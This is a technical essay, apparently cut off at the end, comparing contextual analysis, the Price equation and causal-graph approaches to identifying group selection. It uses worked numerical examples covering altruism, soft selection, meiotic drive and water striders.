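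As *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* emphasises, a group effect produces group selection only if the groups differ, and c2 describes only how fitness depends on the group. If every group had two carriers of the altruistic trait, every individual would gain 2.5 offspring from its group. But Var(X) would be zero, so this benefit would not raise the carriers' share, which would fall because of the cost of altruism.

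### Whether to count the individual in its own group

The group mean includes the individual whose fitness we want to explain. In a group of four, each individual makes up a quarter of its own social environment. An alternative associated with Nunney, the neighbour approach, uses the mean of the other members instead. If we call this mean N, the regression is

w = a + d1x + d2N + e

For groups of equal size n, Lehtonen gives formulas for converting one set of coefficients into the other. In the notation used here, they are c1 = d1 − d2/(n − 1) and c2 = d2 × n/(n − 1).

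The difference can be large in small groups. The altruism rule w = 2 − x + 5X becomes w = 2 + 0.25x + 3.75N, so the individual effect changes from −1 to +0.25. Both numbers are correct because they measure different effects. The −1 compares carriers with non-carriers in groups of the same make-up. The +0.25 is the net gain from becoming a carrier while the neighbours stay the same, since a carrier gives up one offspring and gets 1.25 back.

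The choice therefore affects what we can conclude about costs and benefits. *Plant cooperation* interprets the individual effect in contextual analysis as the cost or benefit to the actor of helping, and the group effect as the cost or benefit to others. In the example, this interpretation fits the neighbour coefficients, because a carrier gains a net 0.25 and gives its three groupmates 3.75 in total. It does not fit c1 and c2, which are the cost before any return and the full contribution of five, including the carrier's own share. *Kin selection theory and the design of cooperative crops* similarly notes that coefficients based on the whole-group mean no longer match the cost and benefit in Hamilton's rule. The mismatch hardly matters in large groups, because an individual gets back so little of what it contributes.

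The neighbour approach divides evolutionary change into an individual part, d1Var(x), and a group part, d2Cov(N, x). In the population of eight, carriers and non-carriers have the same proportion of carriers among their neighbours, so Cov(N, x) is zero. The individual part is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, which is the whole change. The group part for the same altruistic trait is therefore zero in the neighbour approach, compared with 0.25 in the Price partition and 0.3125 in contextual analysis.

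Okasha (2004), in *Multilevel Selection and the Partitioning of Covariance*, compared three techniques for dividing selection between levels and found none of them wholly satisfactory. For detecting by-products, however, the choice between the group mean and the neighbour mean makes no difference. The conversion formulas show that c2 is zero exactly when d2 is zero, so either both regressions show an effect of the group on fitness or neither does. The neighbour approach is more practical where groups have no clear boundaries, as in a field of plants with overlapping neighbourhoods.

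### Group traits that are not averages

The group trait in the regression can also be an emergent trait, meaning one that no individual has, such as population density, group size or the structure of a social network. If Z is such a trait, the group part of the change is c2Cov(Z, x) instead of c2Var(X), because Z is not the average of x. For example, crowding may greatly reduce everyone's fitness, but it changes the proportion of carriers only if carriers tend to live in more or less crowded groups than non-carriers do.

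Researchers usually standardise traits measured in different units by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance). Each coefficient then gives the effect of a typical difference in that trait. Standardisation can change the relative strength of the two effects. In the altruism example, the group effect is five times as large as the individual effect in raw units (5 against −1), but only two and a half times as large after standardisation, because the standard deviation of the group means is half that of the individual values. The group effect's contribution to evolutionary change is only 1.25 times as large as the individual effect's (0.3125 against −0.25).

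Researchers also have to decide which mean to subtract. If they measure each individual relative to its own group, the regression becomes

w = a + c1(x − X) + (c1 + c2)X + e

The coefficient on the group mean is now c1 + c2, the slope from the Price equation, so it again includes the by-product of individual selection. For eyesight it would be 2, although the group has no effect on anyone. Excluding by-products therefore requires keeping the differences between groups in the individual trait.

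*Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild* scaled individual traits within each group and year, and group traits across all groups over 19 years. The reasons were biological: selection is relative, and the scale should match the process that produces it. The group traits were emergent properties of social networks rather than averages, so the formula above does not apply directly. But the scaling removes any differences between groups in their members' own traits. If those differences affect fitness and are correlated with the group trait, the group coefficient can still absorb their effect.

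### Why the number of groups matters

The coefficients so far describe eight individuals whose fitness follows a known rule. In a real study, researchers estimate the coefficients from data, and c2 is usually much harder to estimate than c1. Every group with variation in the trait provides information about the slope within groups, and measuring more individuals makes the estimate of that slope more precise. Estimating the slope between groups requires comparing group means, and each group has only one. With two groups, a straight line always passes through both means, so there is no scatter from which to judge the error.

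Suppose that group means have a standard deviation of 0.25, as in A and B, and that unmeasured differences between sites cause group fitness to vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 offspring. The standard error of the slope between groups, which is the typical size of its error, is then about 0.5/(0.25 × √G), where G is the number of groups. This is 0.45 with 20 groups and 0.22 with 80. A group effect of 5 would be obvious in either study, but an effect of 0.5 would be indistinguishable from noise with 20 groups and only just detectable with 80. Measuring a thousand individuals in each group would not help, because groupmates share a site. An analysis that treats all individuals as independent observations will therefore make the group effect look much more certain than it is.

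### False group effects

Contextual analysis removes by-products of selection on a trait only if the regression includes that trait. Suppose that trait x has no effect, but good eyesight adds two offspring, and everyone in group A has it while nobody in group B does. Members of A then have four offspring each, and members of B have two. Carriers of x do no better than non-carriers within either group, so c1 is zero, but the slope between groups is 2/0.5 = 4. The regression therefore gives x a group effect of 4, which is actually a by-product of selection on eyesight.

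To correct for eyesight by measuring it and adding it to the regression, researchers would need groups in which good eyesight does not always occur with a high frequency of carriers, or individuals within the same group that differ in eyesight. These two groups are not enough, because eyesight is always good where carriers are common and always bad where they are rare.

Shared surroundings cause the same problem. In the earlier example of rich and poor ground, the offspring numbers were the same as under altruism, so the regression again gives a group effect of 5, although the proportion of carriers has no effect on anyone. If researchers know which property of the ground matters, they can add it as a predictor. If they don't, sampling more groups will make the estimate more precise but won't remove the bias.

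A curved relationship between a trait and fitness can also look like a group effect. Okasha and Paternotte warn that c1 and c2 measure direct causal influence only if fitness depends linearly on the individual trait and the group mean. For example, suppose one herd has two zebras with speeds of 0 and 2, and another has two with speeds of 1 and 3. Each unit of speed adds one offspring up to a speed of 2, which is enough to escape any predator, and extra speed adds none. The zebras then leave 0 and 2 offspring in the slower herd and 1 and 2 in the faster one. The average slope within herds is 0.75 and the slope between them is 0.5, so the regression gives a group effect of −0.25. Living among fast zebras looks harmful, but only because speed above 2 adds no offspring. This error cannot occur when the trait is either present or absent, because a straight line fits two trait values perfectly.

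### Groups of identical members

Contextual analysis does not work when the members of each group are identical. Every individual's trait then equals its group's mean, so x = X, and the regression reduces to w = a + (c1 + c2)x. The data determine the sum of the two effects but not either effect separately, a problem statisticians call collinearity. Contextual analysis therefore cannot solve Sober's zebra example, the case that shows most clearly what is wrong with the Price partition. The fast herd leaves four offspring per member and the slow herd two, so the effects add up to 2. The individual effect could be 2 and the group effect zero, if each zebra's own speed decides whether it escapes. The group effect could instead be 2 and the individual effect zero, if lions choose which herd to attack by its average speed, which Sober also suggested.

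Estimates become unreliable well before groups are completely uniform. If 95% of the trait's variance lies between groups, the standard error of the individual effect is about four and a half times as large as it would be if the trait were unrelated to the group mean, all else being equal. Errors in the two effects also tend to offset each other, so a study may estimate their sum well but leave the split between them very uncertain.

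Uniform groups are common in nature because many organisms form clones. Okasha and Paternotte discuss them in response to Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen, who argued in 2009 that clonal groups are the clearest case of groups that evolve adaptations of their own. But some clones, such as groups of non-social aphids, consist of individuals that do not interact. If one such group outgrows another, that is what Williams called a fortuitous benefit.

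Okasha and Paternotte suggest asking what would happen if members of the same group differed from one another. In the zebra example, we replace one member of the fast herd with a slow zebra. If only individual speed matters, the newcomer will leave two offspring, as it would in the slow herd, and its three companions will still leave four each. If only the herd's average speed matters, all four will leave 3.5 each. The regression can now separate the two effects. This makes the question clear, but to answer it we would need an experiment or a good understanding of zebras and lions to know what the newcomer's fitness would be.

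Shelton and Michod instead compare an individual's fitness in its group with the fitness it would have alone. They developed this comparison for models of the volvocine algae, which range from single cells to large colonies. The simplest colonies have few cells and grow from a single founder, so the models treat them as uniform. Selection then has two parts: the covariance of the trait with the fitness that cells would have alone, and its covariance with the difference that the group makes to their fitness. Suppose a fast zebra would leave 3.5 offspring alone and a slow one 2.5, compared with 4 and 2 in their herds. Each part is then 0.25, so half of the change would have happened without herds.

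This comparison suits the algae because single-celled relatives give some idea of how a colony's cells would do alone. In Shelton and Michod's model, a cell that puts more into growth divides sooner but is more likely to die, and living in a larger colony reduces that risk. Cells in colonies therefore evolve a balance between growth and survival that would serve them badly alone. The fitness they would have alone can eventually fall towards zero while the colony thrives. If every kind of cell would die outside a colony, this solitary fitness no longer varies with the trait, and all selection among colonies counts as specific to the group.

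## Soft selection: when every group has the same output

A group can affect its members' success even when every group leaves the same number of offspring. Suppose each group lives on a territory that can feed eight young, and strong animals take more of the food than weak ones. Every group then raises eight young, but an animal raises fewer of them if its groupmates are strong. The Price equation finds no selection between groups in this case, while contextual analysis does.

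Wade (1985), in *Soft Selection, Hard Selection, Kin Selection, and Group Selection*, distinguishes soft from hard selection by where numbers are limited. Under soft selection, the limit applies within each group, so selection among the members doesn't change how many offspring the group contributes. Groups with fitter members can contribute more under hard selection, because the limit applies to the whole population. A fixed supply of food or nesting sites in each group would produce soft selection, as would a rule that gave every team of AI agents the same quota of copies.

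For Wade, selection between groups requires that groups differ in both mean fitness and mean trait value, and that the two are correlated. Soft selection rules out this correlation by definition. Groups may still differ in output, for example because some territories are larger, as long as output is unrelated to the trait.

### Eight offspring from each group

In the same population of eight, fitness is now w = 2 + 2x − 2X. Carriers leave two more offspring than non-carriers in the same group, and both types leave fewer offspring in groups with more carriers.

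| | Offspring per carrier | Offspring per non-carrier | Total offspring | Carriers' share, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2.5 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.75 → 0.9375 |
| Group B | 3.5 | 1.5 | 8 | 0.25 → 0.4375 |
| Both | 2.75 | 1.25 | 16 | 0.50 → 0.6875 |

Both groups average two offspring per member, so the between-group term is zero. The within-group term is the slope (2) times the within-group variance (0.1875), which equals 0.375, the whole covariance. Contextual analysis divides the same 0.375 into an individual part of 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 and a group part of −2 × 0.0625 = −0.125.

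The coefficient is negative because every group has the same output, so the slope between groups, c1 + c2, is zero. The two coefficients are therefore equal in size and opposite in sign, but their contributions to evolutionary change differ in size because individuals vary more than group means do.

### Why some biologists count this as group selection

Goodnight, Schwartz and Stevens argued in 1992 that soft selection includes group selection, because an individual's fitness depends on its group. A carrier leaves 3.5 offspring in group B and 2.5 in group A. In *Multilevel selection* (2005), Goodnight interprets the negative group effect as a constraint on what individual selection can achieve.

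Suppose that all eight individuals competed for the 16 places in a single pool, with each carrier winning three and each non-carrier one. Carriers would take 12 places. When eight places are reserved for each group, carriers take only 11, because most of them are in group A, competing with each other. The lost place is one sixteenth of the total, or 0.0625, which equals the size of the group part, 0.125, divided by the mean fitness, 2. The negative term therefore measures a real reduction in how fast the trait spreads.

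Okasha worked through a larger case, with 50 large and small animals in five groups of ten. Each group leaves 20 offspring, and the large animals get more than their share. The proportion of small animals falls from 0.5 to 0.29, a change of −0.21. Contextual analysis divides this change into −0.35 from individual selection and +0.14 from group selection. Small size is a handicap, but small animals tend to live with other small animals, so they face weaker competition.

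An obvious objection is that selection at any level requires fitness differences at that level, a principle biologists associate with Richard Lewontin. Okasha replied in 2004 that the principle certainly holds for MLS2, but that whether it holds for MLS1 is the very point in dispute. He admitted that neither side could decisively refute the other, and by 2006 he had come to regard the result contextual analysis gives for soft selection as intuitively wrong.

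### Why others do not

*Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* denies that soft selection involves group selection, because changing a member's trait only changes how the group's output is divided among its members. Suppose one of group B's three non-carriers becomes a carrier. Its output rises from 1.5 to 3, and each of its three groupmates loses 0.5, so the group still leaves eight offspring. On this view, the group mean affects fitness only by setting the strength of the competition each individual faces, and that competition is part of individual selection.

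Sober and David Sloan Wilson also told Okasha that they saw no group selection in this case. Their definition of a group cannot settle the matter, because members competing for a fixed supply clearly affect each other's fitness. *Is there such a thing as "group selection" in the contextual analysis* (2015) goes further, arguing that what counts as group selection in contextual analysis never takes place at the level of groups. It arises because different types of individual live, on average, in different surroundings, which makes it a form of frequency-dependent selection on individuals. In the example, the group mean is 0.25 higher for the average carrier than for the average non-carrier. With a group effect of −2, this difference reduces carriers' average lead by half an offspring, from 2 to 1.5.

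That argument would also apply to altruism, where the group part is positive for the same reason, so anyone who accepts it has to give up contextual analysis as a test for group selection. Wade's position also has a problem, because under hard selection it treats by-products, as in the eyesight example, as selection between groups.

Gardner (2017), in *Group Selection*, defines between-group selection to include both meanings. It is the part of natural selection due either to the effect of a group's character on individual fitness or to differences in fitness between groups. Under soft selection, a group's character affects individual fitness even though all groups have the same fitness. Selection on eyesight meets only the second condition, because groups differ in fitness but their character has no effect on individual fitness.

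### One fitness rule, two mechanisms

The rule w = 2 + 2x − 2X can also arise without a quota. Suppose carriers gather more food, which adds two offspring to their own total, but also spread a disease that reduces every group member's total by 2X. The two groups then have the same output only because the benefit and the harm happen to be the same size.

Contextual analysis describes this second case well, since there is a benefit to the individual and a separate harm to the group. The Price equation's between-group term is zero only because these two effects cancel. Bourrat (2016), in *Generalizing Contextual Analysis*, makes this point in general terms and concludes that the Price equation gives the intuitive answer on soft selection for the wrong reason. That conclusion seems right for the disease but not for the quota, where group output would stay the same however large the carriers'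 advantage became. The numbers in the table are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing the mechanism or running an experiment that blocks one of the two effects.

Repeated observations can also help. If the two coefficients stay equal and opposite across many sites or years, a quota is a much better explanation than coincidence. Goodnight describes a field study of the jewelweed *Impatiens capensis* in which larger plants made more of their closed, self-pollinating flowers, while plants with larger neighbours made fewer. The two effects were about equal and opposite, which agrees with the constant yield law in plant ecology, by which a plot produces roughly the same total over a wide range of planting densities.

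A negative group effect alone therefore does not show that a trait harms groups. Whether carriers raise or lower a group's output depends on the sum c1 + c2. If the rule were w = 2 + 2x − 3X, the sum would be −1 and groups with more carriers would leave fewer offspring. Both methods would then detect group selection against the trait.

Bourrat also objects to using contextual analysis for soft selection. In Bourrat's example, individuals are black, grey or white, and two groups have the same average shade but different mixtures. In one group, black individuals average four offspring and white individuals average two. In the other, black individuals average five and white individuals average one. A regression on individual shade and average shade must predict the same fitness for a black individual in both groups, so it can't account for this difference. Bourrat proposes adding a factor that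 varies from group to group, as in the hierarchical models that social scientists use.

The example shows that an average can be too crude a summary of the competition. However, the simpler of Bourrat's two models cannot explain these figures. In that model, the extra factor raises or lowers everyone's fitness in a group equally, but here black individuals do better in the second group and white individuals do worse. The effect of shade itself must differ between groups, which the more complex model allows. The objection does not apply to the population of eight, because when a trait is either present or absent and groups are the same size, the group mean determines the exact mixture.

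### Between soft and hard selection

Débarre and Gandon studied regimes between soft and hard selection in 2011. One simple way to get such a regime is to give each group some places of its own, which together make up a proportion s of the total, and open the rest to the whole population. Weighting the single-pool rule, w = 1 + 2x, by 1 − s and the quota rule, w = 2 + 2x − 2X, by s gives w = 1 + s + 2x − 2sX. Mean fitness is 2 for any s.

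| Places reserved for groups | Price: between groups | Price: within groups | Contextual: group part | Contextual: individual part | Carriers' share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (hard) | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Half | 0.0625 | 0.375 | −0.0625 | 0.5 | 0.719 |
| All (soft) | 0 | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.5 | 0.6875 |

In the middle row, both methods detect group selection, but in opposite directions. It favours the trait under the Price equation, because group A still leaves more offspring than group B, but opposes it under contextual analysis, because carriers still suffer from competing with each other.

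Many people would say that there is no group selection in the top row, where only an individual's own trait matters, and none in the bottom row, where no group outproduces another. They should presumably say the same of the middle row, which is just a mixture of the two, but neither method gives zero there. *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* explains that an intermediate regime fits neither method's assumptions. The Price equation treats all competition between individuals as taking place within groups, and contextual analysis treats an individual's own trait as having the same effect everywhere.

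### Meiotic drive

The same disagreement appears one level down, with genes in place of individuals. Most animals and plants carry two copies of each gene, and a gamete (an egg or sperm cell) receives one of them. Normally each copy gets into half the gametes, but in meiotic drive one version of the gene, or allele, gets into more than half. We can treat the two copies in an organism as a group, with x = 1 for allele A and x = 0 for allele B. An organism is then an AA, AB or BB group, with X equal to 1, 0.5 or 0.

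Suppose first that every organism produces three gametes, and that two of an AB organism's three carry A. Each copy in an AA or BB organism gets into 1.5 gametes on average, while in an AB organism A gets into two and B into one. These numbers fit the rule for soft selection, w = 1.5 + x − X. Most biologists would say that all the selection is between alleles, since the organisms are equally fertile. The Price equation gives the same result, but in contextual analysis the genotype, the pair of alleles an organism carries, has an effect.

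In an example from Okasha's 2006 book, the organisms also differ in fertility. AA produces four gametes, AB three and BB two. Two of AB's three gametes again carry A.

| Genotype | Gametes | Gametes per copy of A | Gametes per copy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 4 | 2 | – |
| AB | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| BB | 2 | – | 1 |

Allele A has a fitness of 2 and allele B a fitness of 1 in every genotype, so w = 1 + x. Contextual analysis therefore finds no selection between genotypes, even though AA organisms produce twice as many gametes as BB organisms. If the three genotypes occur in the proportions 1:2:1, the Price equation assigns 0.125 to selection between organisms and 0.125 to selection between the alleles within them, which is much closer to how a geneticist would describe it.

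The example depends on a coincidence. If meiosis were fair, an A allele in an AB organism would get into only 1.5 gametes, and the drive raises this to exactly 2, the same number as in an AA organism. Okasha argued in 2004 that such a coincidence has no theoretical importance, and that the analogy between groups and genotypes is weaker than the matching formulas suggest. A group's output is the sum of what its members produce, whereas an allele's success follows from the reproduction of the organism that carries it.

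Bourrat defends the regression approach differently, arguing that alleles and organisms belong to separate biological hierarchies, so meiotic drive is a case of MLS2, where contextual analysis does not apply. This argument is hard to accept for Okasha's example, where the fitness of both organisms and alleles is measured by counting gametes. Meiotic drive remains a good reason to prefer the Price equation when members of a group compete for shares of a common output.

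### Effects that do not add up

Another way to defend contextual analysis in these cases is to drop the assumption that individual and group effects simply add together. Competition for a fixed supply rarely produces a rule as simple as w = 2 + 2x − 2X. Suppose instead that each group has eight places and a carrier is three times as good as a non-carrier at winning them. Carriers leave 2.4 offspring in group A and 4 in group B, while non-carriers leave 0.8 and 1.33. The advantage of being a carrier is therefore 1.6 offspring in A and 2.67 in B. It is larger in B because there are more weak competitors there.

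An ordinary contextual regression averages these two advantages, giving an individual effect of 2.13 and a group effect of −2.13. No individual has an advantage of 2.13, and the average would fall if more groups resembled group A, even with the same rules of competition. Adding the product of x and X to the regression allows it to describe both groups correctly, but the group is then no longer a separate force acting equally on all members. Meiotic drive has the same structure, since it multiplies whatever the organism produces, and allele A can gain from it only when paired with allele B.

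Under this defence, however, there is no definite answer to how much of the change was due to group selection. Part of a carrier's advantage in group B exists only because it has the trait and its groupmates are weak. Assigning that part to the individual or to the group would be arbitrary, like saying how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

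## Screening off, causal graphs and experimental tests

A quota on each group's offspring and a shared disease can produce the same fitnesses, so no calculation on the fitnesses alone can show which one produced them. Philosophers of biology have looked for a test that identifies the level at which selection acts. They tried conditional probabilities first and then causal graphs, and the graphs led to a proposed experiment.

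### Brandon's criterion

Brandon (1982), in *The Levels of Selection*, distinguished the level at which selection acts from the units of selection. Genes may be what passes from one generation to the next even if selection acts on whole organisms.

Brandon's criterion for the level is screening off. A variable A screens off another variable B from an outcome E if

P(E | A and B) = P(E | A) ≠ P(E | B)

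where P(E | A) is the probability of E given A. Once we know A, learning B tells us nothing more about E, but once we know B, learning A still does. Air pressure, for example, screens off a barometer's reading from the chance of a storm.

Brandon argued that an organism's phenotype, meaning its body and behaviour, screens off its genes from its reproductive success. If we paint a pale moth dark, the chance that a bird eats it changes although its genes do not. A mutation that has no effect on the moth's body or behaviour does not change that chance. Brandon means expected reproductive success, which he calls adaptedness, so a moth that happens to die in a thunderstorm doesn't count against the claim.

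We can apply the same test to an individual's trait and the mean of that trait in the individual's group. The table gives each individual's chance of surviving to breed under three kinds of trait, for the population of eight (three carriers in group A, one in group B). Average survival is 0.7 in group A and 0.5 in group B for all three kinds.

| Trait | Carrier in A | Non-carrier in A | Carrier in B | Non-carrier in B |
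|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps only the bearer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Helps all members equally | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Helps all members at a cost to the bearer | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

When the trait helps only its bearer, the individual's trait screens off the group mean, so a carrier's chance is 0.8 in either group. When it helps everyone in the group equally, the group mean screens off the individual's trait. When it helps the group but puts its bearer at a disadvantage within it, neither variable screens off the other.

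The criterion is similar to contextual analysis. If fitness depends linearly on the individual's trait and the group mean, the trait screens off the group mean when c2 is zero and c1 is not. Contextual analysis also estimates the size of each effect, which may be why researchers mostly use it to identify what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) calls interactors, the entities on which selection acts directly. The entry warns against the common mistake of assuming that groups that are interactors must also have adaptations of their own. Selection can make an existing type more common without producing anything new. Dark peppered moths, for instance, spread when industry changed their surroundings, but they had existed before.

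### Where screening off fails

The screening-off criterion picks out no level of selection for help that lowers the helper's own fitness, the case that started the debate. We could apply the criterion to the output of groups instead of the survival of individuals, and ask whether the group mean screens off the traits of individual members.

As a matter of logic, the group mean can never screen off a full list of which members carry the trait, because the list fixes the mean and the mean therefore adds no information to it. For example, a group of four can have three carriers in four ways. If all four lead to the same output, the list and the mean predict that output equally well, and neither screens off the other. If the output also depends on which members are the carriers, the list predicts it better and screens off the mean. In groups of identical members, where x = X, neither screens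 off the other.

One way to repair the criterion is to ask what would happen if we changed one factor and held the other fixed. We could keep three carriers in the group but change which members they are. If output stays the same, it depends on the number of carriers and not on which members they are. We could also keep an individual as it is and move it to a different group. In the last row of the table, moving a carrier from B to replace a carrier in A raises the moved carrier's chance of survival from 0.35 to 0.65. These comparisons give sensible answers, but they concern interventions, whose results we may not be able to infer from the probabilities in a population as we find it.

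The example of genes and phenotypes may also reflect causal order rather than level of organisation. The phenotype comes later than the genes in the causal chain that leads to reproduction, and later causes generally screen off earlier ones. The current in a wire screens off the position of the switch from the brightness of the lamp, but the wire is not at a higher level of organisation than the switch. A group is not a later stage of its members, so Brandon's success with organisms gives little reason to expect the same with groups.

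Finally, an unmeasured variable such as rich ground can mislead this test just as it misleads contextual analysis.

### Okasha's causally adequate descriptions

A causal graph makes assumptions about such influences explicit. Each arrow represents a direct influence, and leaving an arrow out means assuming there is none. For a trait like eyesight, the graph has one arrow, from an individual's trait to its fitness, but if rich ground also affected fitness, it would need its own arrow.

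In 2016 Okasha used causal graphs to compare the between-and-within division of the Price equation with the division used in kin selection theory, which separates the direct effect of an individual's own trait from the indirect effect of its social partners' traits. Both divisions give the right change in the carriers' share, so many biologists regard them as equivalent. Okasha agreed about the arithmetic but argued that one division may be more causally adequate than the other, meaning roughly that its parts correspond better to the causes actually at work.

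The altruism rule used earlier, w = 2 − x + 5X, illustrates the difference, because at least two mechanisms could produce it.

Suppose first, as before, that each carrier gives up one offspring to help every member of its group, for example by sharing food. The graph then has arrows to an individual's fitness from its own trait and from each groupmate's trait. Dividing selection into direct and indirect effects suits this graph. An individual's own trait has a net effect of +0.25 on its fitness, and each carrier groupmate adds 1.25.

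Suppose instead that carriers gather food for a common store, which allows the group to raise 2 + 4X offspring per member. Carriers are often away gathering, so they get a smaller share of the store than non-carriers do. An individual's fitness is then (2 + 4X) − (x − X), which again equals 2 − x + 5X. In this graph, the group's make-up affects its total output, and an individual's fitness depends on that output and on its own share. A between-and-within division suits this graph, with a slope of 4 for output and −1 for the shares.

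Okasha's two problem cases fit the same pattern. The direct-and-indirect division suits a non-social trait, because the causal graph has no arrow from the group to the individual. The between-and-within division suits meiotic drive, because the organism's pair of alleles affects how many gametes it makes, and the alleles then compete for places in those gametes.

Anderson, in *Limits of Causal Modeling*, doubts that the standard tools for causal graphs work for multilevel selection, and calls for new kinds of graph and a change to d-separation, the rule for reading from a graph which variables screen off which others. Trouble can arise because the usual methods involve hypothetically changing one variable while holding others fixed, but a group mean is calculated from the members' traits and is not a separate effect of them. If a group of four has a mean of 0.75 and an individual's three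 groupmates are all carriers, that individual must be a non-carrier. Its trait cannot change while the mean and its groupmates' traits stay the same.

### The Price equation without a causal model

Okasha and Otsuka apply a similar argument to every term of the Price equation. They compare its terms to the money in a purse. Anyone can sort the money into coins and notes, but sorting it does not show how much came from each source. For that, one has to know where the money came from. Likewise, the equation contains no information about what would have happened without one of the causes.

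The counterfactual test removes selection by giving every individual the average fitness while leaving traits and copying errors unchanged. This assumes that fitness doesn't affect an individual's trait or how accurately the individual copies that trait. This causal assumption is usually reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the Price equation.

Individuals without offspring cause a further difficulty because they have no offspring to be compared with. Suppose that one of the four carriers dies childless, the other three leave four offspring each, and the four non-carriers leave two each. If half of the carriers' offspring lack the trait, 6 of the 20 offspring carry it, and the carriers' share falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Without selection, each individual would have left 2.5 offspring. The carriers' share would then have depended on how many of the childless carrier's 2.5 offspring had the trait.

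| Assumption about the childless carrier | Carriers' share without selection | Difference made by selection |
|---|---|---|
| It would have copied its trait perfectly | 0.3125 | −0.0125 |
| Its copying error equals the population's average | 0.286 | +0.014 |
| It would have lost the trait in half its offspring, like other carriers | 0.25 | +0.05 |

Price set the copying error of childless individuals to zero. This choice doesn't affect the simple Price equation, which multiplies each individual's copying error by its fitness, because childless individuals have zero fitness. But it does affect the counterfactual test. In this example, it implies that selection slightly reduced the carriers' share, although carriers left three offspring on average and non-carriers two. Okasha and Otsuka argue that for causal purposes we should use the error a childless individual would have made if it had reproduced.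 We can't observe that error, but we can estimate it from parents with the same trait, as long as childless individuals would have copied their traits in the same way.

With a causal graph, the terms can have a causal meaning. In Okasha and Otsuka's basic graph, one arrow runs from a parent's trait to its fitness and another to the trait of its offspring. If nothing else links fitness with the offspring's trait, the change in the average trait is

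Δx̄ = S × h + b

where S is Cov(w, x)/w̄, h is the regression slope of offspring trait on parent trait, and b is the average copying error. In the last row of the table, S is 0.1, h is 0.5 and b is −0.25, which gives the actual change of −0.2. Each of the three quantities could in principle change without the others. Equal fitnesses would make S zero, for example, and leave h and b as they were.

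Okasha and Otsuka describe a different causal graph, in which S, h and b do not represent separate causes. They imagine a gene that makes its bearers more fertile but also leads them to live where radiation is high. The radiation kills some of them and causes mutations in their offspring, so the gene's effect on behaviour influences S, h and b together. They therefore recommend treating the terms as estimates of quantities in a causal model that researchers have stated beforehand and can test.

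### Glymour's and Frank's readings

Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, criticises this account on several grounds, one being that hidden common causes can make causal effects impossible to estimate. Glymour argues that Okasha and Otsuka's own approach leads to such cases and that they ignore the problem for the sake of simplicity. They do say that, for simplicity, they assume the unmeasured causes of fitness are uncorrelated with those of the offspring's trait. This assumption could easily fail if, for example, rich ground allowed parents to raise more young and also made those young larger. Parents with many offspring would then tend to have large ones, even if the parents' own size affected neither the number of offspring nor their size.

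Glymour also considers the counterfactuals poorly justified, and would rather base a causal account on partial derivatives of the right-hand side of the equation. A partial derivative is the rate at which a result changes when one quantity changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In the formula above, the derivative with respect to S is h, so if h is 0.5, increasing S by 0.01 would add 0.005 to the change.

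This avoids having to imagine a population without any selection. However, it still makes the causal assumption that S can change while h and b stay the same, which would be false in the radiation example. The objection about hidden causes seems more serious, because field studies can rarely rule them out.

Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, comes to a conclusion close to Okasha and Otsuka's by simpler algebra. When two quantities p and q both change, the change in their product is

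p′q′ − pq = qΔp + p′Δq

where primes mark the new values. The average trait is a sum of such products, each type's frequency times its trait value. The Price equation follows if we first let the frequencies change with the trait values fixed, and then let the trait values change at the new frequencies. In the example with the childless carrier, the first step raises the carriers' share from 0.5 to 0.6, and the second lowers it to 0.3.

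We could also take the steps in the opposite order. If all carriers copy their trait equally badly, the losses alone would lower the share from 0.5 to 0.25, and the fitness differences would then raise it to 0.3. Selection contributes +0.05 in this order and +0.1 in the original one, although the steps add up exactly to the total change in both.

For Frank, causal meaning enters only when someone interprets the regression coefficients as effects and chooses a what-if comparison, which specifies what stays fixed. That choice depends on the question being asked and can't be derived from the algebra. Economists use the same algebra to study wage gaps. They separate the part due to differences in education from the part due to differences in what each group earns per year of education, and they have debated for decades which group's figures to use as the reference. They often care most about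 the second part, since it may reflect discrimination, whereas R. A. Fisher, who used a similar division to isolate natural selection, treated the corresponding part as background.

### Two models of individual fitness

*Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* presents a causal model for each method, showing what must be true of a population for that method to describe the causes correctly. Both models divide an individual's fitness into an individual component and a group component, but they differ in what influences the individual component.

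| | Individual component | Group component |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual analysis | c1x | c2X |
| Price equation | c1(x − X) | (c1 + c2)X |

In the model behind contextual analysis, the individual component depends only on an individual's own trait. A trait such as eyesight has the same effect on its carrier's fitness whoever the groupmates are. In the model behind the Price equation, the individual component depends on how an individual compares with its groupmates, so the graph has an extra arrow from the group mean to the individual component. These components add up to zero within each group because one member's gain is another's loss, as when the members share a fixed quota of offspring.

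The two rows of the table have the same sum, c1x + c2X, so every combination of individual trait and group mean gives the same fitness in both models. Researchers could randomly assign individuals to groups and groups to sites. This would remove the influence of rich ground and other hidden causes and give trustworthy estimates of c1 and c2. But to tell which model is right, they would also have to interfere with one of the pathways between the group mean and fitness.

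### Stopping female water striders from leaving

The paper proposes such a test for water striders, insects that live on the surface of streams. Aggressive males mate more often, but females tend to leave patches where males harass them, so all the males there have fewer mates. Eldakar and colleagues measured both effects and used contextual analysis because it controls for by-products of individual selection. That reason justifies the method only if aggression gives the same advantage on every patch, because otherwise there are no by-products to control for.

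It might be if females respond less to unaggressive males no matter who else is present. It would not be if males compete for the females on their patch, for example by guarding their mates from rivals. The two possibilities correspond to the contextual model and the Price model.

Researchers can test which model applies by keeping the females from leaving the patch. This blocks the pathway by which aggression reduces the number of mates there, but should leave any competition between the males intact. If a male's fitness no longer depends on how aggressive the other males are, the contextual model is right, but if it still does, the Price model is more appropriate.

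Suppose groups A and B are two patches of four males, carriers are aggressive, and w = 4 + 2x − 4X. The table shows the offspring per male before the intervention and what each model predicts if both patches keep the same number of females.

| | Aggressive male in A | Other male in A | Aggressive male in B | Other males in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Females free to leave | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Females confined, contextual model | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
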